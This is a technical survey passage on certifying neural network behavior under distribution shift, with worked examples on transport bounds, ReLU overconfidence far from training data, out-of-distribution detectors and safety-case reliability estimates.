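Suppose the loss is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.01 and stays there. Let P be uniform from 0.97 to 0.99, and let Q be P shifted right by 0.05, so it runs from 1.02 to 1.04. The slope is zero within 0.01 of every input from P. Setting L = 0 on that basis would give a bound of 0 on the risk under Q, but the actual risk is 1. Measuring slopes around inputs from Q as well wouldn't help, because the slope is also zero there and the loss rises only in the gap between the two distributions. The correct constant, L = 100, gives a valid bound of 5, which is useless because the loss never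 exceeds 1.

Safe values of L therefore tend to be large. According to Chu, one of the two usual certificates, the global Lipschitz bound, is often conservative. The other, built from the average gradient at the data, is accurate only as the shift approaches zero and is not a true upper bound.

Chu's alternative takes the largest increase in loss within distance t of any training input, as a function of t, and draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. In the example, this curve rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.02 and then stays flat. For a shift of 0.05 it gives a bound of 1 instead of 5, and for a shift of 0.005 it gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. The curve must account for large distances even when the shift is small, because a small average shift allows a few inputs to move far. So this method also requires knowing the loss well away from the data, although it makes better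 use of that information.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) sets out to connect the transport bound with neural network verification. It assumes covariate shift, a known limit on W₁ between the two input distributions, and a bound on the model's slope over the whole input space. The paper has small worked examples but no experiments. In one example, the model is f(x) = wx + b and the loss has slope at most 1. Sorting the two samples of inputs and matching them in order gives their distance ρ, and the bound adds ρ·|w|.

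For networks, they propose using a verifier to get the slope bound, dividing the range of an output over a set by the radius of a ball inside that set. The result does not bound the slope. For the loss in the example above, on the interval from 0 to 2 (radius 1), the rule gives a slope of 1, but the true slope reaches 100. The transport bound would then put the risk under Q at 0.05 instead of 1.

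### Labels that change with the inputs

The derivation above assumed that examples keep their labels when they move. Gokavarapu and colleagues instead assume covariate shift, where each input has the same correct label under P and Q. They measure only the distance between inputs. Their proof compares the losses at x and x′ using the label at x for both, which is not justified when the labels at x and x′ differ.

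Suppose the correct label is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, under both P and Q. All inputs from P are at 0.49 and all inputs from Q are at 0.51, so this is pure covariate shift with a distance of only 0.02. A classifier that always answers 0 has zero slope, so the bound on its error under Q is 0, but its actual error is 1.

One repair is to define the distance between two examples with different labels as infinite. The bound is then valid, but in this case it is also infinite. Another is to add a term for the change in labels, as Chen and Xia (2026) do in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Their bound has the form

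error under Q ≤ error under P + L · (covariate term) + K · (concept term)

L is the slope of the loss with respect to the input, and K is the loss's slope with respect to the label. The covariate term is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a small penalty that makes the best matching unique. The concept term is the average difference between the labels of matched inputs. In the example, with the absolute difference as the loss, the bound is 0 + 0 · 0.02 + 1 · 1 = 1, which equals the actual error.

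Concept shift usually means that the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a message that was acceptable last year might count as spam this year. Chen and Xia point out that this definition fails if Q contains inputs that P does not. P doesn't determine any labels there, so the comparison can take any value. Their term is well defined because it compares labels at two different inputs, but it can be large even when the labeling rule stays the same, as in the example.

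Chen and Xia tested estimates of the bound on three tasks. In one, a network trained on 60 enzyme families used 20 features to predict the temperature stability of enzymes from 120 other families. Most of the estimated bounds lay just above the measured errors, and changes in the labels accounted for much of the difficulty. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits with shifted colors, the estimates tracked the test error closely. They were much looser on PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, but still followed the same trend.

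For both image tasks, the researchers measured distances between the networks' internal representations, so L applies only to the final linear layer. This keeps L manageable, but a small change to an image can still change its representation a lot.

The distances are also hard to estimate. Two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can look far apart, and this error shrinks slowly as the samples grow. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the apparent distance between the halves. The corrected estimate is much closer to the true distance but can fall below it, so the final number is an estimate of a bound, not a certificate.

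### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

Estimating the concept term requires labeled examples from Q, because two possible versions of Q can have the same inputs but opposite correct answers. A two-class classifier with an error of 0.1 on one version has an error of 0.9 on the other, and no number of unlabeled inputs can distinguish the two versions. Gokavarapu and colleagues therefore treat covariate shift as an assumption. They also give a case where all the labels change and the error rises from 0 to 1, however small the distance between the inputs.

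The assumption behind the coverage bound has the same weakness. With unlabeled inputs, we can count how many fall in C, but we can't check whether their labels match those at the centers.

Labeled examples from Q make much of this machinery unnecessary. With 1,000 of them, the error under Q is, with 95 percent confidence, at most the observed error plus 0.04, without using L or a distance. Chen and Xia's decomposition can still help determine whether the inputs or the labels caused a loss of accuracy. A certificate for shifts that haven't happened yet has to assume something about the labels.

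### How much a small shift can cost

If inputs keep their labels when they move, the worst case depends strongly on how the movement is limited. W₁ limits the average distance inputs move, W₂ limits the root mean square distance, and W∞ limits the distance any single input moves. Under W∞, only the neighborhoods around inputs from P matter, so local certificates for a representative sample apply directly. Under W₁, an adversary can leave some inputs in place and move others farther than the average limit.

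Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and their nearest misclassified versions are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 away. If each image can move by up to 0.03, the first two can become errors, so worst-case accuracy is 50 percent. If only the average movement is limited to 0.03, the movements can total 0.12. Making the first three images errors uses 0.08. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move 40 percent of the fourth image's probability the full 0.10, so worst-case accuracy falls to 15 percent.

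In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build attacks. They searched for nearby misclassified inputs, then calculated the most damaging way to allocate the budget. The table shows the lowest accuracy any attack reached for one ResNet-18 network per dataset, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel value.

| Dataset | Limit | No shift | W∞ | W₂ | W₁ |
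|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

These figures come from attacks, so the true worst cases are at least this bad. For the CIFAR-10 network, any transport bound that adds L times the W₁ distance to the ordinary error therefore needs an L of at least 23. Natural shifts are rarely this damaging, but a guarantee for every distribution within the limit has to cover the ones that are.

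Certified radii limit the damage without a global L. Let a be the share of inputs from P that the classifier gets right with a certified radius above r. At most W₁/r of the probability can move a distance of r or more, since otherwise the average movement would be larger than W₁. If we count all of that as errors, then

error under Q ≤ (1 − a) + W₁/r

With a = 0.6, r = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the error is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. This bound relies only on local certificates, but a must describe fresh inputs from P, not just training points. The true labels must also stay the same when the inputs move.

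### Robust training

Distributionally robust training finds weights that minimize the worst risk over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), robustness at a given distance on test data typically requires a larger distance in training, but too large a distance may harm performance on ordinary data.

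A low worst-case training loss is weak evidence of a low worst-case error. Le and colleagues prove that ranking models by worst-case risk always agrees with ranking them by worst-case accuracy only if the loss is essentially the error count. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With three classes, a model that gives the correct class just over a third and each of the others just under a third is right, with a loss of about 1.10. A model that gives the correct class just under a half and another class just over a half is wrong, but has a lower loss of about 0.69. Le and colleagues also attacked trained CIFAR-10 networks and found pairs that the two measures ranked in opposite orders.

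### Smoothing-based certificates

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for L. Two nearby inputs with added noise are hard to tell apart, so the model's average accuracy on them must be similar, however steep the original network is. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, turn this into a bound for whole distributions. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein-1 distance of ε,

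drop in accuracy ≤ erf(ε / (2√2·σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, a distance of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points and a distance of 0.5 at most 38. The noise supplies a slope bound of about 0.4/σ over the whole input space, which is what measurements around training points could not provide. The price is that the noisy model may be less accurate to begin with.

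Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by the settings of an image transformation instead of by pixels. For color shifts, these settings control how much red, green and blue are strengthened or weakened. A visible color change is a large distance in pixel space but a small one in these settings. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certifying a whole distribution took 100,000 samples and about 25 seconds. A variant that keeps one randomly chosen color channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1 percent for color shifts of any size.

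That guarantee covers only shifts that the chosen transformation can produce. An image that it can't produce, or one with a different label, counts as infinitely far from the original. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather and facial expressions to future work. An earlier paper, *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), acknowledges that its worst-case measure can't be calculated in practice because nobody can describe the shifted distribution precisely.

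*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same inputs, and needs neither noise nor slopes. The method works for any model with a bounded loss, and it gave the first informative certificate of this kind on ImageNet. But the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum whenever the distributions share no inputs, however close together their inputs are. The method therefore suits changes in how often familiar inputs occur better than changes that introduce inputs P never produces.

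### Calibrated thresholds

A guarantee that is easier to obtain uses calibration data from the distribution of interest. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, to each calibration image and record the largest movement of the class scores, multiplied by √2. They choose a threshold that, say, 95 percent of these values stay below. If a new image's margin exceeds the threshold, the method certifies that none of the six changes will flip the prediction. With that threshold, the chance that an image is certified and its prediction still flips is at most 5 percent, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs.

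The calibration images need no labels, so they can come from Q. The method requires them to be exchangeable with the new images, meaning that the order of the images carries no information. If the distribution shifts after calibration, the threshold may be too low. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) corrects for shifts that move each calibrated value by at most a known amount η by adding η to the threshold. For example, a threshold of 1.2 with η = 0.3 becomes 1.5.

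Kalita and Singh also tested whether stability under the six changes helps detect wrong answers. On clean images, stability did worse than the model's confidence. It helped on images with added noise, but not on kinds of shift absent from the data used to fit the detector.

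## Behavior far from the training data

The bounds for shifted inputs all require extra information, such as a slope limit that holds between the two distributions or calibration data from the new one. Without it, the network still returns an answer for every input, usually with a probability.

### Confidence along a ray

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability that its softmax gives to any class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for a ReLU classifier, confidence approaches 1 along almost any ray from the origin. A ray consists of the inputs αx, where x is fixed and α grows without limit. The proof has four steps:

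1. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex. A ray can't leave a region and return to it, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. The ray therefore visits each region at most once and stays in the last one forever.
2. In that last region every score is affine, so the score of class k at αx is α·(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for class k and aₖ is a constant.
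3. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually leads, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, the sum goes to 0 and the confidence to 1.

Suppose a two-class classifier uses the two-unit network f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) to score class A, and always gives class B a score of 0. At the training points 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it chooses A with a confidence between 55 and 69 percent. Beyond x = 1, A's score is 2 − x, so B leads once x passes 2. The confidence in B is 73 percent at x = 3, 95 percent at x = 5 and 99.97 percent at x = 10, although no training point favored B.

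The theorem doesn't apply in the other direction. Both scores are 0 for every negative x, so the confidence stays at 50 percent. Hein and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in any region. They consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network and know of no way to make training violate it. The "almost any" in the theorem excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

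The theorem covers convolutions, residual connections, leaky ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling, because they all keep the network piecewise affine. Dividing the scores by a constant "temperature" only delays the effect. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example is 69 percent at x = 10 but 99.99 percent at x = 100. Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each score is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training points. The bumps fade with distance, so Hein and colleagues can prove that the probabilities become nearly equal far from those points.

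The inputs must also be unbounded, but pixel values have a fixed range. To test how much this matters, the researchers multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and at least 98.7 percent still received a confidence above 95 percent.

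Other inputs, such as time, have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts of disease scores and reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution just a few years beyond the observed time points.

### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues propose a remedy for images. They fill half of each training batch with noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixel values at random and then blurring the result. A penalty pushes the network toward equal probabilities for all classes on these images. In a stronger version, called ACET, an attack first changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, and the penalty applies to the changed image.

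The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. Equal probabilities would give 0.1.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | ACET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise changed by an attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

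The remedy did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its benefit extended from noise to images of house numbers, but not to CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. The simple noise penalty also failed on inputs close to the noise images it was meant to handle.

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9 percent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

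### Guaranteed low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtain a guarantee by changing the model. Their method estimates two probability densities, p_in for images from the task and p_out for other images, and uses them to mix the network's answer with a uniform one. For M classes,

probability of class y = w · (network's probability of y) + (1 − w) / M

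w = p_in / (p_in + λ·p_out)

where λ sets how common the other images are assumed to be. Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, and every bump in p_out is wider than every bump in p_in. Far from the data, the narrower bumps fade faster, so w goes to 0 and all classes become equally probable, however confident the network is.

Suppose there is one input variable and two classes, λ = 1, and p_in and p_out are Gaussians centered at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At x = 0, w is 2/3, so the confidence can be as high as 83 percent. At x = 5, w is 0.00017, so the confidence is at most 50.01 percent.

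The same formula limits the confidence over a ball of inputs, because the distance to each bump's center can change by at most the ball's radius. Meinke and Hein took 200 random noise images and, for a network with ten classes, calculated the largest ball around each image where the confidence provably stays below 11 percent. As expected, attacks inside these balls never produced a confident prediction. Their network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for an ordinary network.

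The mixing doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so it helps only if the system acts on low confidence, for example by asking a person. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar images where p_in is high. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, a random familiar image received higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one only 80 percent of the time.

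Another way to get a guarantee is to put a density on the network's internal representation. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, relies on such a theorem from an earlier model, NatPN. Along almost any ray, the representation eventually moves off in a straight line, so a suitable density goes to zero along that line. The theorem requires the rows of the matrix in each region to be linearly independent, because otherwise the representation could stay still while the input moves away.

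### Weights that training leaves unchanged

An input close to the training data can also be unfamiliar if it differs from them in a direction in which they never varied. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyzes the case where all training inputs lie in a flat subspace. After a suitable rotation, every training input has the form (x, 0), with zeros in the directions perpendicular to the subspace.

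The gradient for a first-layer weight is an error signal multiplied by the input coordinate that the weight acts on. This product is always zero for the perpendicular coordinates. He, Tsai and Ward show in a lemma that gradient descent, with or without random batches, therefore leaves these weights at their initial random values. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks these weights toward zero.

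Suppose the one-unit network max(0, x + w·y) is trained to output x on inputs with y = 0 and x between 0 and 1. Every value of w fits this data perfectly, so training leaves w at its random initial value. If that value is 0.7, the output at (1, 3) is 3.1, and if it is −0.7, the output is 0. "The output is x + 0.7y" is an exact local explanation of the first network at every training point with x > 0, but the training data did not determine the 0.7.

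He, Tsai and Ward illustrate this with an MNIST classifier that was 98.14 percent accurate. They found the direction in which the digit images vary least and changed the first-layer weights along it. The output for an image of a 2 stayed the same. When they also moved the image in that direction, the output changed, and the predicted digit could change too.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained networks on 5,000 points with three informative coordinates and two that were always zero. They then replaced the zeros with random values and measured the mean squared change in the output. As their theorems predict, this change grew with the square of the size of the initial weights and with the square of the new points' typical distance from the subspace containing the training data. Under the theorems, each later layer can also magnify the change by a factor of up to that layer's norm.

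Weight decay reduced this change, but a stronger penalty also raised the training and test errors. Adding noise of size σ to the last two coordinates during training helped too. The mean squared change was then roughly proportional to

1 / (σ² · N^β)

for N training points, with β between 0.33 and 0.46, so ten times as much data reduced it only by a factor of two to three. In linear networks, the time needed to learn the perpendicular weights grows like 1/σ², which is 400 when σ is 0.05.

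The lemma requires the data to lie exactly in a flat subspace. MNIST comes close, partly because some pixels near the edge are black in every image. In directions where the data vary only slightly, training still adjusts the weights, but slowly.

### Straight lines outside the data

Extrapolation is more regular in some settings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks to imitate known functions and tested them outside the range of the training inputs. Beyond that range, the outputs along rays from the origin soon became almost exactly linear. A straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variance in these outputs at every network depth and width tested.

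Having finitely many linear regions guarantees that a network's output eventually becomes linear along a ray, but not how far out this happens. Xu and colleagues prove that the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting where the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small.

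The result helps predict which functions a network can extrapolate. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, which keep bending along a ray. With suitable training settings, they could learn the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

For a linear target, how well the network extrapolated depended on the training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns the target everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In d dimensions, 2d points are enough if one lies on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. The error was much larger when some inputs were always positive, or when one input was held constant. The last case closely resembles the one that He, Tsai and Ward analyze, since the data contain no information about how the output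 should change with that input.

These results don't automatically carry over to smooth activations. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output moved away from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

### Drift toward a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved toward the best constant prediction, the one that would minimize training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a standard classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10 percent.

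The researchers tested networks on eight datasets with several kinds of shift, including added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews from different sources. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the network's average prediction was to the constant. The pattern held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for three losses. It did not hold for some inputs, such as adversarial examples.

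Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Representations of unfamiliar inputs lie less in the directions that the weight matrices amplify, so they shrink from layer to layer. The constants b then dominate the output, and in the trained networks they alone produced nearly the best constant prediction. A theorem for simplified ReLU networks supports part of this account, but it assumes inputs of length at most 1 and doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs will lie less in the amplified directions, which the researchers leave as a hypothesis.

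A designer can use the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant prediction is a cautious action. In one test, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1·1 − 0.9·4 = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that predicts rewards drifts toward abstaining. Such networks abstained more often as the shift grew and increasingly outscored standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

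This and the theorem that confidence approaches 1 can both hold for the same network, although they seem to conflict. Kang and colleagues studied changes that keep images within their normal range, whereas the theorem describes inputs that grow without limit. The main networks in their own theorem have no constants, so multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies the output by 1,000. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 gives one of two classes a lead of 0.01, the confidence is 50.2 percent. At 1,000 times that input, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995 percent.

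The measurements are also more consistent with each other than the papers' main claims suggest. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise than on test images, which is consistent with the drift, but its average confidence on noise was still 0.825. An attack on the same noise images raised that average to 1.000. A trend in averages therefore gives little protection against particular inputs. Kang and colleagues also say that they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

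### Detectors based on activation ranges

A detector can flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the answer. Ji and colleagues' density score does this with on/off patterns, and other detectors use the ranges of the activations. The method in *Outside the Box* (2019) records hidden-layer values for the training examples of each class, groups similar examples, and stores the smallest and largest value of every unit in each group as a box. The detector raises an alarm if a new input's values at that layer fall outside every box for the predicted class.

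*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* replaces this yes-or-no test with a score. One version counts the values outside their ranges, and another adds up how far outside they are. Both use the score from the closest box. In the two-unit network, the pre-activations at the training points range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the first unit and from −0.8 to −0.2 for the second. At x = 3 they are 3 and 2, so the count is 2 and the total distance is 4.4. At x = 0.9, where the explanation "output equals input" is still exact, the count is also 2, but the total distance is only 0.2.

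For image networks, the method summarizes each channel (the output of one filter at all positions) by its minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions where it is on. It also uses the values just before the class scores. The number of boxes per class is about the square root of the number of training images. The best version averages the scores for all classes, weighting each by the network's probability for that class.

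The tests used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "far" unfamiliar images from "near" ones. For CIFAR-10, the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and the near sets contain objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. "Boxes" is the averaged distance score, and "confidence" flags inputs the model classifies with low confidence.

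| Network trained on | Far, boxes | Far, confidence | Near, boxes | Near, confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0% | 31.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.0% | 35.4% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22.7% | 51.5% | 68.0% | 65.7% |

The boxes cut false alarms substantially on far images but did slightly worse than plain confidence on near images in three of the four cases. For the largest task, catching 95 percent of near images meant flagging about two-thirds of the familiar ones. The boxes' AUROC, the measure also used for Ji and colleagues' ranking, ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 on far images and from 0.78 to 0.91 on near ones.

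Even the best false alarm rate in the table can be too high to be practical when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, an 18 percent false alarm rate produces about 1,800 false alarms alongside 95 correct ones.

### Inputs that a tested detector can miss

A detection rate is an average over the unfamiliar inputs in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of them but misses others that nobody tested. If the system later receives only those others, the detection rate is zero, even though the earlier test was accurate. The measured rate can be used to estimate performance on new inputs from the same source as the test inputs, but no one can draw a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs.

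Meinke and Hein's experiments show that a detector's performance can change abruptly. One established detector measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average for each class. It separated CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When an attack searched the balls around such noise images, the AUROC fell to 0.00, so the detector ranked the altered noise as more familiar than real photographs. A model trained on a large collection of unrelated images scored 0.99 on the original noise and also fell to 0.00 under attack. ACET kept an AUROC above 0.95 on all five datasets, but the attack still succeeded on 3 to 3.5 percent of the noise images for SVHN and CIFAR-100.

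Improving a detector on one kind of input can make it worse on another. For the CIFAR-100 network, extending the boxes from the last hidden layer to four more layers raised the AUROC on far images from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered it on near images from 0.80 to 0.76, a drop that testing only far images would have missed.

Some input changes don't affect a network's activations. If a sensor read zero throughout training and weight decay shrank its weights to zero, a later reading of 5 changes neither the output nor any hidden value. Any detector built on hidden values will miss this change, even if the correct answer depends on that sensor, but a range check on the raw inputs would catch it.

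If the first layer's weights in a fully connected ReLU network have full rank, so that different inputs always give different pre-activations, the boxes accept only a bounded set of inputs and exclude very distant ones. The version for image networks loses this property because it divides most of its features by their overall size. Far along a ray, the on/off pattern stops changing and the rescaled features approach fixed values. The anomaly score therefore levels off, possibly below the threshold, while the confidence goes to 1.

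An accepted input can also lie in a linear region that contains no training examples. If n of the monitored values can be either positive or negative within a box, the box can contain pieces of up to 2ⁿ activation regions. A local explanation computed at a training point in the box is exact in only one of them.

Detectors can also fail in the opposite direction, by flagging inputs that the network gets right. A network that has correctly learned a linear target is right at any distance from the training data, but a range detector will still flag its distant inputs. Rocha and colleagues tested a related case with a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the center. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3 percent of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based scores marked those queries as the most uncertain, while ensembles of ordinary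 networks answered them confidently and wrongly.

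## Local evidence in safety cases

A detector's false alarm rate and a classifier's certified radius each describe one component, but an operator or regulator has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects the component evidence to that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often write safety cases in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The case starts with a top-level claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe in this harbor". An argument explains why a set of narrower claims would establish it. Each narrower claim gets its own argument, until the claims rest directly on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Any assumption an argument needs becomes a side-claim with its own support. Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative, has a similar structure but calls the parts goals, strategies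 and solutions.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for arguing that robots containing trained networks are safe. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the first argument replaces it with "the system meets all its safety requirements". A side-claim has to show that a system meeting those requirements is acceptably safe. Later arguments divide the requirements among the components, until the classifier has a maximum allowed failure rate.

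The main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. In a hazard study, experts ask what would happen if each signal in the vehicle were late, missing or wrong. A wrong object label, for instance, can lead to a bad route and then to a collision. A fault tree combines the probabilities of such events. For example, the vehicle might hit a cable only if the classifier mislabels it and a sonar backup also fails. If the target is at most one collision per million encounters and the backup fails once in 100, the classifier can make at most one such error per 10,000 encounters.

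That figure assumes the two failures are independent. If the backup fails in a tenth of the cases where the classifier fails, the limit drops to one error per 100,000. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn that a difficult input is likely to make both parts of such a system fail, and they call dividing a target between dependent parts an open problem.

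The target comes from law or a chosen benchmark, not from the mathematics. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues favor human performance as the benchmark for underwater inspection, but little historical data exists on how well divers and remote operators do.

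### The sum over cells

Zhao, Banks and colleagues start from the coverage bound. If all inputs are equally likely, the classifier's error rate is at most the share of inputs outside the certified neighborhoods. The verification software could have a bug, or a neighbor could have a different true label, so they have an assessor attach a confidence level to the bound. How to choose that level is another open problem.

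Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, replace the single share with a sum over small cells:

failure rate = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The probabilities pᵢ come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use. The method has four steps:

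1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between differently labeled examples in the dataset sets the size.
2. Estimate each pᵢ by placing a smooth bump on every collected input and adding up the bumps.
3. Take the correct label of a cell from the examples in it, then test the classifier on random points in the cell to estimate λᵢ. If the examples in a cell have different labels, set λᵢ to 1.
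4. Multiply, add, and combine the uncertainties into an upper confidence limit.

Many cells contain no examples. In those cells, the researchers treat the classifier's own most common prediction as the correct label. The table lists the six assumptions they state and a way each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The estimates for all cells are independent | One flaw in the data affects many cells |
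| Differently labeled inputs keep a minimum distance, which the dataset reveals | A later example lies closer |
| The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile | The developers balanced the classes for training |
| All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label | The cell crosses a true class boundary |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | It is consistently wrong in some area |
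| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Lighting or weather favors one part of the cell |

The second and fourth assumptions can fail even on simple images. Dong and colleagues estimate that differently labeled MNIST digits are at least 0.74 apart, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Tramèr and colleagues turned one digit into another without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. Such images may be rare in ordinary use, but the distances between images in a dataset don't rule them out.

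### Case-study results

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility. The challenge is to build a classifier for points in a square and put an upper limit on its failure rate. The points might represent traffic lights, where the dangerous error is mistaking red for green. They also tested the method on two artificial datasets of the same kind and two image datasets. "Average over cells" means that every cell has the same weight, and "weighted" means that the weights come from the operational profile.

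| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Average over cells | Weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the Siemens data, the profile raises the estimate because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common. For images, the researchers compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divided the compressed space into cells, and examined only the most probable ones. At their reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

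The weighted failure rates for the points look too low. If the test set is a random sample from the operational profile, the classifier's error rate on it already estimates the failure rate in use. That error rate is 3.7 times the weighted figure for the Siemens data and 9.6 times for the sparse data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures to robust classifiers. Another likely cause is the treatment of empty cells. The classifier's own vote supplies the label for an empty cell, so a cell where the classifier is wrong throughout gets a failure rate of zero. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data.

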